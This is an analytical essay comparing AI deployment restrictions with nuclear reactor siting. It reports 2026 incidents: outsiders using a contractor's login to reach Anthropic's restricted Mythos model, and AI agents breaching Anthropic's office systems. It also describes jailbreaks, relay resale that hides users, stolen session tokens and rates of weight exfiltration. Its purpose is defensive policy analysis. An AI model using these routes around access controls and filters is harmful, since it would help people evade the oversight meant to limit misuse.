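# Deployment restrictions as boundaries on AI harm, compared with reactor siting and exclusion zones

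## How siting rules limit the harm from a reactor accident

Deployment restrictions are limits an AI developer places on who can use a model and for what. The developer may keep the model on its own servers, check who its customers are, reserve some abilities for vetted users, block dangerous requests, search its traffic for misuse, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model's training. Developers take these measures because they worry that a capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

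Reactor siting is an older practice with a purpose similar to that of deployment restrictions. A nuclear reactor holds a large stock of radioactive material, and engineers cannot rule out an accident that releases some of it. Regulators therefore estimate how much could escape, how far the wind would carry it and what dose people nearby would receive, and they keep those people far enough away for the dose to stay under a limit. This bounds the harm, because in a specified accident a person at a given distance receives no more than a given dose. Whether deployment restrictions bound the harm from AI in the same sense, or only make it rarer, depends on what makes the reactor calculation work.

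### From the core to the boundary

The American method goes back to *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), a three-page rule from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power in the United States. The calculations are in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), which engineers usually call by its number, TID-14844.

An applicant starts by assuming the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident considered credible. For a water-cooled reactor, this has usually meant that a main coolant pipe breaks clean through, the water flashes into steam and the uncooled fuel melts. Radioactive material then escapes through the fuel's metal cladding and the cooling system's piping, leaving the containment building as the only remaining barrier.

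The source term is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that the applicant assumes will escape from the damaged core. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that all of the noble gases (such as xenon), half of the halogens (the family that includes iodine) and 1% of the solids reach the air of the building, together about 15% of the core's total radioactivity. They also assumed that half of the released iodine sticks to walls and equipment. These figures rested on judgement. They wrote that an engineer can estimate fairly closely what a core contains, but that the quantity an accident would release is "unpredictable".

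Because no containment building is perfectly airtight, the applicant assumes that it leaks a fixed share of its contents each day, 0.1% in the guide. The wind carries the leak towards a person directly downwind. DiNunno and colleagues deliberately chose poor weather, with a wind of one metre per second that never changes direction and stable air that mixes slowly. Most parts of the United States have these conditions 15 to 25% of the time. The person breathes in the passing cloud, iodine collects in the thyroid, and the applicant calculates the dose. The applicant then repeats the calculation for greater distances to find where the dose drops to the limit.

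The 1962 rule turns this into three distances. The exclusion area is the land around the reactor where the operator can control all activity and remove people. Its boundary must be far enough away that a person standing there for the first two hours of the release receives no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose equal to 0.01 sievert.) The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents that the authorities could protect them in an accident. The same two limits apply to a person who stays at its outer edge while the entire cloud passes. The population centre distance runs from the reactor to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 residents, and it must be at least one and one-third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

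The Atomic Energy Commission explained that it added the extra third because accidents worse than the assumed one were conceivable, and protective measures might not be feasible in a large town. The added distance keeps such towns well beyond the edge of the low population zone. It still grows and shrinks with the assumed accident, because the zone's radius comes from the same calculation. The Commission also declined to call 25 or 300 rem acceptable doses for the public. It used them as reference values for judging sites, on the understanding that a serious accident would be extremely unlikely.

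### Testing the leak rate

The leak rate is the only input that a plant can measure directly. Under Appendix J of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), water-cooled reactors are licensed on condition that their containments pass leak tests before operation and at intervals afterwards. In the overall test, operators pump the building up to the pressure it would reach in the design accident, seal it, and calculate the leakage from the change in the ratio of pressure to temperature. Hill, in *A Successful Approach to Containment Integrated Leakage Rate Testing*, considers this the only test that demonstrates a containment's ability to limit releases after a loss of coolant. Operators also test for local leaks. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, once found that many utilities misunderstood how the local results bear on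 the overall one.

The plant's licence documents specify the permitted leakage rate. At one plant, the NRC conditions limit leakage to 0.1% of the containment's air, by weight, per day, the same rate DiNunno and colleagues assumed. A second plant has the same NRC limit and must reduce measured leakage to three-quarters of that limit before it returns to any state that requires the containment.

### The rules in force in 2026

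The 1962 tests are still law for older plants, and their current text is in *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* on eCFR, the federal government's online code. A later version applies to applications since 10 January 1997, the dividing date given in NRC's *Reactor Site Criteria*. This version, eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria*, keeps the exclusion area, the low population zone and the factor of one and one-third, and takes its dose limits from another part of the code.

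Those limits are now a single figure of 25 rem "total effective dose equivalent", which covers external radiation and inhaled material together. The eCFR rules for early site permits apply this limit at the exclusion boundary to any two-hour period after the release begins, so a plant cannot pass merely because its worst leakage comes late.

The NRC published Part 53, an additional framework for new reactor designs, on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The eCFR text requires the same three distances for Part 53 sites, and the reprint in CustomsMobile's *Population-related considerations* has the same 25 rem limit for the exclusion boundary.

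On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a larger revision of its licensing and siting rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two tiers of reactors, with lighter siting reviews for those whose accidents would do less damage. The NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas but would accept denser ones if an assessment of risks and benefits to society justified it. It would also be easier for applicants to use "mechanistic" source terms, which they calculate for their own design instead of using a standard assumption. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

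### A worked example

This example assumes a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts and counts only iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days and accounts for more than half of the thyroid dose at the exclusion boundary. Once the core has run for some time, iodine-131 decays as fast as it forms, at about 25,100 curies per megawatt. (One curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) This figure comes from 3.2 × 10¹⁶ fissions per second per megawatt, 2.9% of which yield iodine-131. The rest of the release calculation is multiplication using the guide's inputs.

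| Stage | Calculation | Iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|
| In the core | 25,100 curies per megawatt × 3,000 megawatts | 75 million curies |
| Airborne in the containment | half leaves the cooling system, half of that stays airborne | 19 million curies |
| Outside after two hours | 0.1% a day for one-twelfth of a day | about 1,600 curies |

The unrounded release is 1,570 curies. The dose then follows from one line:

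dose = release × dispersion factor × breathing rate × dose factor

The dispersion factor converts a release into the exposure at a point downwind. For a leak at ground level it equals 1 ÷ (π × wind speed × sideways spread × vertical spread). In the guide's weather the plume has a spread of about 50 metres sideways and 9 metres vertically at a distance of one kilometre (both are standard deviations), which gives 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ seconds per cubic metre. A person at work breathes 10 cubic metres of air in eight hours, or 3.47 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per second. Each curie of inhaled iodine-131 gives the thyroid 1.48 million rad, and for this kind of radiation one rad counts as one rem. Hence:

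1,570 × (7.2 × 10⁻⁴) × (3.47 × 10⁻⁴) × (1.48 × 10⁶) ≈ 580 rem

Inhaling less than half a thousandth of a curie has given the person a dose almost twice the thyroid limit. Adding the other four iodine isotopes in the guide brings the dose to about 1,060 rem. In this weather, the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, so the exclusion boundary would have to be about 2.3 kilometres from the reactor. DiNunno and colleagues' table of distances stops at 1,500 megawatts, with an exclusion radius of 0.88 miles (1.4 kilometres), a low population zone reaching 13.3 miles and a population centre distance of 17.7 miles.

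An applicant with less land can reduce the release instead. The guide gives no credit for water sprays or air filters inside the containment, which by its estimate could lower the dose by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. Even a factor of 10 would lower the dose at one kilometre to about 106 rem. Many commenters on the draft rule objected that a sample calculation in it put too much weight on isolation and too little on engineered safeguards, and the Atomic Energy Commission moved the calculation into the separate guide.

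For the low population zone, the exposure period lasts until the cloud has passed. Over that time the same reactor would leak about 216,000 curies of iodine-131, nearly 140 times the two-hour figure. This is only a little over 1% of the iodine that was airborne inside, because the rest decays before it can leak out.

Most of the simplifications behind these numbers raise the calculated dose. By the guide's estimates, shifts in the wind could cut it by a factor of 2 to 50, ordinary weather by 5 to 1,000, and falling pressure in the building by 5 to 10. But the dose could also be higher than calculated, because the total release into the containment could be six times as large as the guide assumes, and the release of long-lived material 99 times as large. DiNunno and colleagues also checked their distances against reactors that utilities had already built or proposed. For the Dresden plant,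 the calculated and actual exclusion distances were both half a mile. For a Consolidated Edison reactor, the calculated distance was 0.48 miles and the actual distance was 0.30. They presented the procedure as one that roughly reproduced existing practice, so the bound rests partly on physics and partly on earlier judgements about suitable sites.

### When the containment holds and when it fails

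Evaluations of this kind assume that the containment building stays intact and leaks at its design rate, according to an NRC description of the maximum credible accident. DiNunno and colleagues warned that if the building failed at the outset, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude". An NRC study of leak testing found that regulators could let the permitted leak rate rise by a factor of 10 to 100 without much effect on the estimated risk to the population, presumably because most of that risk comes from accidents that break or bypass the containment.

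The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a favourable case. In March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes left the core of a reactor of about 2,800 megawatts without enough cooling, and part of it melted. The containment largely held. Millions of curies of xenon and krypton, which the body hardly absorbs, escaped, mostly through pipework that led into a neighbouring building. But the presidential commission under John Kemeny estimated that only 13 to 17 curies of iodine-131 were released. The 1962 assumptions give about 200,000 curies for a core of that size over the whole accident. Much of the difference arose because most of the iodine stayed dissolved in water. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and many other residents left too.

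The NRC later developed a revised source term, but its staff still judged the 1962 version adequate to protect the public. The NRC (1998) planned to let operating plants choose whether to adopt the new one.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out external power, emergency generators and several backup batteries at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the disaster as its example of a common cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers of protection at once. Without power, the operators could not keep three reactors cool. The cores melted, and the containments leaked far faster than they were designed to. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later estimated that 100 to 500 petabecquerels of iodine-131 were released, or roughly 3 to 14 million curies.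 Under the 1962 assumptions, intact containments around cores of the same combined power would have released about 440,000 curies.

Japanese authorities widened the evacuation radius from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres within a day and told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. Weeks later they also evacuated places farther to the north-west, where fallout was heavy. The NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles away. In the United States, according to the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, emergency plans for large plants set a zone of about 10 miles to protect people from the passing cloud and one of about 50 miles to protect them from contaminated food and water.

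The siting calculation would have missed much of this harm even with a better estimate of the release. Caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, kept people out of their homes for years, but the dose tests cover only exposure while the cloud passes. The American rule also lets an applicant assess several reactors on one site separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. Three reactors can meet that condition even if one wave could cut power to all of them.

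### What the bound rests on

Five properties of a reactor accident make the method possible. The core's power limits how much iodine it can hold, so even a total release would be at most about six times the radioactivity that the guide assumes will enter the containment. The hazard also weakens with distance and time. In the weather the guide assumes, moving ten times farther away cuts the inhaled dose to about a thirtieth, and half of the iodine-131 decays within eight days.

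The material would also escape from one building at a fixed address, so a regulator can draw a boundary around it and an operator can clear the land inside. Plant staff can test the barriers too, by pressurising a containment and measuring its leak rate. The result gives some evidence of how the same building will behave in an accident, at least up to the test pressure.

The last property, and the easiest to overlook, is that no opponent is looking for gaps in the containment or steering the release towards a town. The dose calculation does not include an attacker. The NRC treats sabotage separately, and its siting rules in the eCFR require applicants to show that the site allows adequate security plans. A copied AI model neither decays nor thins out as it travels, so at least some of the five properties are in doubt for AI.

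### The pathway from a model to harm

A consequence pathway is the chain of steps by which a hazard harms people. In a reactor accident, radioactive material escapes from the fuel and then the containment, spreads through the air and is inhaled. The pathway for a language model depends on people's choices and can be described in five steps. Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

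| Step | In the example | Restrictions that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model has learned how to find and exploit flaws in software | Domain-restricted models: the developer builds the model to lack ability in a dangerous field, usually by leaving material out of its training data |
| Access | The attacker gets to use the model | Hosted access, customer verification, restricted tiers |
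| Request | The attacker asks for help with the break-in | Request filters that check what users ask |
| Answer | The model supplies working instructions or code | The model's training to refuse; request filters that also check answers |
| Human action | The attacker breaks in and demands money | None directly; usage monitoring may uncover the plan in time |

With hosted access, customers use the model through the servers of the developer or a cloud provider. Customer verification checks who users are, where they are and whom they work for. A restricted tier is a version of the model with fewer safeguards, open only to vetted users, so it affects both who gets access and which answers they can get. A request filter is a separate AI classifier that blocks or redirects requests it classifies as dangerous. In usage monitoring, the provider analyses stored requests and answers across conversations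 and accounts. Because this happens after the model has answered, monitoring mainly serves to block access for the next attempt.

Most of these measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The attacker in the example could run such a model on rented hardware, without the developer's verification, filters or monitoring. The only remaining safeguards would be any limits the developer placed on the model's abilities before publication and its training to refuse harmful requests, which the attacker could undo.

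Users look for ways past a model's safeguards even when the developer keeps the weights. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block, for instance by presenting the request as part of a fictional story. It changes only the request, so the user doesn't have to steal the weights or forge an identity. Ee and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had already found ways to generate such prompts automatically.

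### Scholarship on the nuclear analogy

For about a decade, scholars of AI policy have drawn on nuclear history, mostly that of weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and the objections to them. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the size of the risk, and the technology changes quickly.

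Hatz acknowledges the differences but still defends the comparison. It gives researchers concepts for describing dangerous competition and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz argues that it can also show which policies would fail, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear measure would not work for AI.

The newest group in the review covers domestic safety regulation and comes closest to reactor siting. One proposal in it would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds, which is how nuclear safety regulation works. Others cover regulators' powers, liability and incident reporting. Hatz's account of this group does not mention siting or exclusion zones.

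Ee and colleagues valued reactor engineering for its principle of defence in depth, under which several layers of protection should be independent of one another, differ in design and have backups. Still, they advised against copying it. Nuclear plants come in a small number of well-understood designs, operators can shut them down into a safe state, and their accidents tend to follow one course, from a melting core to the spread of radioactive material. AI systems can fail in many more ways, and engineers find it harder to estimate how often a software safeguard will fail than a hardware one. AI developers also face many adversaries who search for weak points, which is why Ee and colleagues preferred cybersecurity as a model.

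These are good reasons not to apply reactor rules directly to AI. They are weaker reasons against using the reactor method to identify the conditions a bound on harm needs, because finding that AI fails to meet one of those conditions is itself useful. The most difficult case comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz discusses. They compared controlling computing hardware with controlling uranium and concluded that releasing trained weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel. A state that guards its uranium keeps others from building a bomb with it, but a developer can guard every chip it owns and still lose control of a model if someone copies a single file.

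## Hosted access: keeping the model on the developer's servers

A server that the developer controls is AI's closest equivalent to a reactor's containment building. Customers send it text and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet. The weights, training code and training data stay with the developer. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave this arrangement its name and argued that it controls dangerous uses better than distributing copies of the model.

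### The case for structured access

Shevlane points out that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which on the right computer can write essays or sort social media posts. Publishing the file gives people both, whereas hosting the model lets them use the tool while the developer keeps the information. Shevlane compares hosting to issuing a keycard for certain rooms of a building.

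On this view, publishing only part of the information does not work well. A hospital can share some facts about a patient and withhold others, but software is practical knowledge, and releasing enough of it for good uses also releases enough for bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online.

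In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, starting with smaller versions that it thought less useful for writing things like fake news. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything and OpenAI could not control what people did to their copies.

The main early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. OpenAI approved users and sorted their planned uses into three groups: those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; those it banned, such as spam; and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it could see how customers used the model and block those who broke them. A developer that hosts its model can also cap the number of requests or give different customers access to different capabilities.

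A developer can restrict who uses a model and for what purposes instead of changing the model. A developer that does not want customers to use its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data. Shevlane points out that it could instead vet customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis.

Such limits would do little if customers held the model's weights, because they could train away the safety features or add an ability that the developer deliberately left out. Customers of a hosted model have no copy to alter. The developer can still offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data, but it runs the training on its own servers and can refuse changes it considers unsafe. A customer can still collect the model's answers and train a new model on them, which is called distillation. Shevlane proposes a quota on requests,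 which would slow distillation but not prevent it.

A developer that hosts its model can also wait for evidence of harm and then narrow or end access. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, relates this to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the US administration had forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its Mythos model, while the National Security Agency could keep using it on classified networks. Such an order would not disable a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

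Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them, and if they share the weights with only a few recipients, they depend on each one to keep them private. Researchers have tried to protect models that run on users' hardware. One method retrains the model into a simpler form that hides its structure and is harder to fine-tune. Another adds weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them, and a third encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. A licence that expires could also restore some of the developer's ability to withdraw the model. But the user owns the machine and the developer cannot see what happens on it, so Shevlane calls this approach "an uphill struggle". Running models locally suits products such as self-driving cars, which may not always have an internet connection.

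Hosting requires servers and staff that many university groups lack, and it lets outside researchers see less of the model. Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would host models for smaller developers, and interfaces through which researchers could submit an analysis program and get back the results.

A harder objection to answer is that hosting leaves decisions about a powerful technology to companies that profit from it. Shevlane replies that publication lets everyone use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. That is true, but hosting does not give the public a say either. Shevlane accepts this and wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for who gets access to which abilities.

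### One model, several environments

In practice, people reach a hosted model through the computers of several organisations, each of which decides who gets a login. This makes the argument for hosting harder to follow than if the boundary separated one developer from one user.

| Environment | Who controls access | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that store and run the model | The developer | Use of the model, or a copy of the weights |
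| Cloud platform that resells the model | The cloud provider | Use of the model, and a copy of the weights if the platform stores them |
| Contractor that works with the model | The contractor | Use of the model with the contractor's permissions |
| Product that a customer builds on the model | The customer | Use of the model within the product's limits |
| Developer's office software | The developer and its software suppliers | Staff messages and customer records |

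A reactor containment also has openings, for pipes and cables, but one operator is responsible for all of them and tests them for leaks. An AI developer depends on access points that other organisations run. It can require security measures by contract and cut off a careless partner, but it may not know about every login its partners hand out. Two intrusions in 2026 began with outside suppliers.

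### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which it describes as a programme for selected organisations to use the model for defensive security work. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, during testing Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working programs to exploit them. Anthropic kept it from general release for that reason.

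A handful of outsiders in a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly from then on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks after the announcement, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

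According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the users got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an outside contractor. The forum's members gather information about unreleased AI models and reportedly acted out of curiosity. Bloomberg's source said they had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm that the access had occurred. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of activity beyond that vendor. The reports also describe people using the model on someone else's servers, which is different from holding a copy. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) describes only access, although its headline could suggest that the weights had got out.

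The boundary therefore seems to have held where it mattered most. It worked less well for withdrawing access, which is one of the main advantages of hosting. The group had used the model for 14 days when Bloomberg published its report, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days later that the group still had access. A developer can cancel a login only after learning that the wrong person is using it. Until then, the absence of any reported attack depended largely on the group's own choices.

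The Next Web attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's, and considers it as much a failure of the vendor's security as of Anthropic's governance. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, put more weight on the number of people with access to Mythos. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that there were probably thousands, at about 40 companies, so a leak "was bound to happen".

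A calculation supports Lindner on this. If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the probability that at least one does is 18% with 200 people (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and 86% with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but for any fixed risk per person, the overall risk rises quickly as a programme grows. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The incident is weak evidence for that, since it involved an insider's login and no foreign government.

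### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a different group, the security startup Cathedral, got into Anthropic's business systems, this time at Anthropic's invitation. Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a disbanded cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The startup worked under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report the flaws they find (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

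Cathedral's version comes from a draft report that the *Washington Post* reviewed. Its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours, through weaknesses in commercial software that the company used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral concluded that flaws in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat the result as a warning.

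凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s reporting, gives Anthropic's version in detail. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. It said the researchers did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, or the AI systems' code or weights.

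Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It told federal officials about the intrusion and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

The two companies interpret the episode differently. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours would then cover only the successful phase of the search. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to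 the absolute minimum.

Both sides have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic sells the models it has to protect. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought that Cathedral had found significant problems, that every company struggles with the risks of connected outside software, and that Anthropic could still have done better. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed Trump administration official, who was more alarmed, as saying that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind.

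The episode is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights. A capable team with AI agents spent days on Anthropic's software and, if Anthropic is right, made no progress. But this was one team working briefly under a set of rules. A foreign intelligence service could keep trying for months and also bribe or recruit staff. Internal messages about unreleased models might help it decide where to look.

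In the exercise, Cathedral tried some of the ways in and found one that led to office data. An overall leak test of a reactor containment produces a leak rate, but this exercise produced no comparable figure, so nobody can calculate from it how likely a determined attacker is to reach the weights.

### Stolen logins and stolen weights

Someone with a stolen login still has to use the developer's servers, so the developer can check each request, limit the number of requests, search stored traffic for misuse and close the account. A login with special permissions may face weaker filters, however. Criminals also trade in stolen logins, so closing one account may not stop a persistent user, but each login still gives limited use for a limited time. In the Mythos case, access lasted at least 16 days, from the announcement to Quiroz-Gutierrez's report.

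Someone who steals the weights faces no such limits and can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, train the model to stop refusing, and pass the file on to others. The developer cannot see any of this or recall the file. Customer verification, request filters, usage monitoring and withdrawal all fail at once for that copy, which is the kind of common cause failure that Ee and colleagues illustrated with Fukushima.

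Shevlane lists strong cybersecurity against theft among the "obvious, preliminary" measures to prevent modification and reproduction. The other measures depend on it, so the most important part of Anthropic's October statement was that Cathedral had not reached the weights.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. A developer can slow this down by capping how much data can leave its servers.

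Suppose a service sends out a million answers a day of about 6 kilobytes each (roughly a thousand words), or 6 gigabytes in total. If the developer sets the cap at twice the normal traffic, a thief could take at most 6 gigabytes a day without exceeding it, and would need 167 days to take the full terabyte. At a billion answers a day, the same rule would allow the whole file to be taken in four hours. A large developer would therefore have to cap individual servers or accounts, since a cap on total traffic would be far too loose.

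Such a cap limits how much can escape in a given time, as a containment's leak rate does. But the pieces of a stolen file do not decay as radioactive iodine does, and the harm is not proportional to the leak, because half of the file is of little use without the rest. The cap therefore protects the weights only if someone notices the theft before the last piece has left.

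## Customer verification and the resale of access

A developer that hosts its model can turn people away, but only if it knows who they are. At a reactor, the nearest counterpart to customer verification is the operator's control over the exclusion area. The operator can see someone standing inside the fence, while an AI provider has to infer who is using its model from an account, a payment and a network address.

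### What each check proves

The simplest checks, payment cards and network addresses, come from online shopping. A working card shows that a bank has accepted somebody as a customer, and a network address shows roughly where a connection starts. Providers can use both to enforce regional bans. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and that OpenAI warns that it may suspend anyone who uses or resells it from an unsupported country. Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support.

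In April 2026, according to Okta's *free tokens for sale*, Anthropic said it would add a stronger check, verifying some new accounts through Persona, an identity verification company. The applicant submits a government ID and a live selfie. The ID shows that a person with that name exists, and the selfie makes it harder to apply with somebody else's passport.

OpenAI asks for identification from people who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. It launched this programme in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A programmer who wants to fix vulnerabilities in a piece of code and an attacker who wants to exploit them may ask for help finding them in the same words, so OpenAI checks who is asking. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, "know your customer"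 checks like those banks use, and other signals such as the condition of the user's device. Persona carries out the verification here too.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members of the programme have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which is a secret cryptographic key stored on a physical device, often a small USB stick. When the member logs in, the website sends a fresh random number, the device signs it with the key, and the website checks the signature. The key never leaves the device, so a fake login page cannot collect it. Members without a passkey can still use ChatGPT, but with the same model access as everyone else.

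| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Someone controls a working card or account | Whether the card is stolen, and who uses the service it pays for |
| Location | Where the connection appears to start | Whether the user is there or is sending traffic through another machine |
| Government ID with a selfie | The applicant looks like the person on the document | Who uses the account afterwards |
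| Employer | An organisation vouches for the user | What the user does outside the job |
| Hardware key | Whoever logs in has a particular device | Whether that person is the verified owner |

An employer check would not have prevented the Mythos incident, because the credentials used to access the model belonged to a forum member who worked for a contractor.

None of these checks shows what a customer intends to do. The main benefit of an ID check is that it makes a ban harder to evade. A banned user who signed up with only an email address can come back with a new one within minutes, but few people have a second passport. A verified user also knows that the provider could give their name to the police.

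### The account holder and the person typing

A provider verifies identity once, when someone opens an account or applies for more access. Biometric Update distinguishes this step, called identity proofing, from the protection of later logins, which passkeys are for. After login, the provider's website gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Programs that use a model through the API send a similar string, an API key, with each request. Anyone who has a copy of either string can usually use the account without verifying their identity or logging in.

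Criminals collect these strings in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that search a computer for saved passwords and tokens. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes a search of a collection of infostealer data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines, and the computers with login tokens were spread across 162 countries. The researchers separately counted the unexpired tokens, which a thief would probably try first.

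A passkey does not help much against token theft, because the thief takes the token after the owner has logged in. Providers can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly or work only on one device. Both measures inconvenience honest customers, whose programs may need to run unattended for days.

A verified owner may also give others access willingly, by lending the account to a friend, renting it out or selling it. The ID, selfie and hardware key will all be genuine, but the provider won't know who is using the account. Stronger login protection makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop an owner from sharing access.

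### What a relay hides

Resellers sell shared access to AI accounts through relays, which are servers that pool the accounts and hide the real user from the provider. The reseller issues each customer a key, and the relay forwards the customer's requests through one of its own accounts and returns the answers. Chinese sellers call these servers transfer stations.

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and use accounts registered abroad.

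| What the provider can look at | Customer connects directly | Customer uses a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The customer's | The relay's |
| Payment | The customer's card | Whatever pays for the pooled account |
| Identity | The customer's, if checked | That of whoever opened the account |
| Pattern of use | One customer's | Several people's, mixed together |
| Text of the request | Visible | Visible |

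The last row matters for the other restrictions. A relay defeats checks on the customer, but the provider still receives the request and can refuse it. However, the provider loses context. It cannot connect one person's requests if the relay spreads them over ten accounts, and it cannot easily separate them from other people's requests on the same account. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that commercial proxies distribute traffic across accounts and cloud platforms, and that the mixture can make malicious activity hard to detect.

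*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* separates legally doubtful sources of resold access, such as pooled free credits, unused quotas, student discounts and shared subscriptions, from plainly illegal ones, such as accounts opened with stolen credit cards. Willison (2026) adds companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots, through which resellers can send unrelated requests at the companies' expense. Willison also notes that resellers often use legitimate open-source software for distributing requests across several accounts.

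Most buyers probably have ordinary reasons for using resold access. SOCRadar, a security company, counts professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the users. Some want a lower price, and others live where the provider does not sell. A few collect answers in bulk for distillation. A regional ban treats all of them alike, so the number of people who evade it is a poor estimate of how many intend harm.

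### How many relays there are

*80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a count of relays that the security company Team Cymru published in September 2026. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays using eight days of internet scanning data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000. Of the first 10,867, all but 58 ran one of two free programs published by the same developer. The newer program can bill each user separately and convert a monthly subscription into API access. Its page lists 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sell model access through relays, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, two sell AI accounts, and two provide related services.

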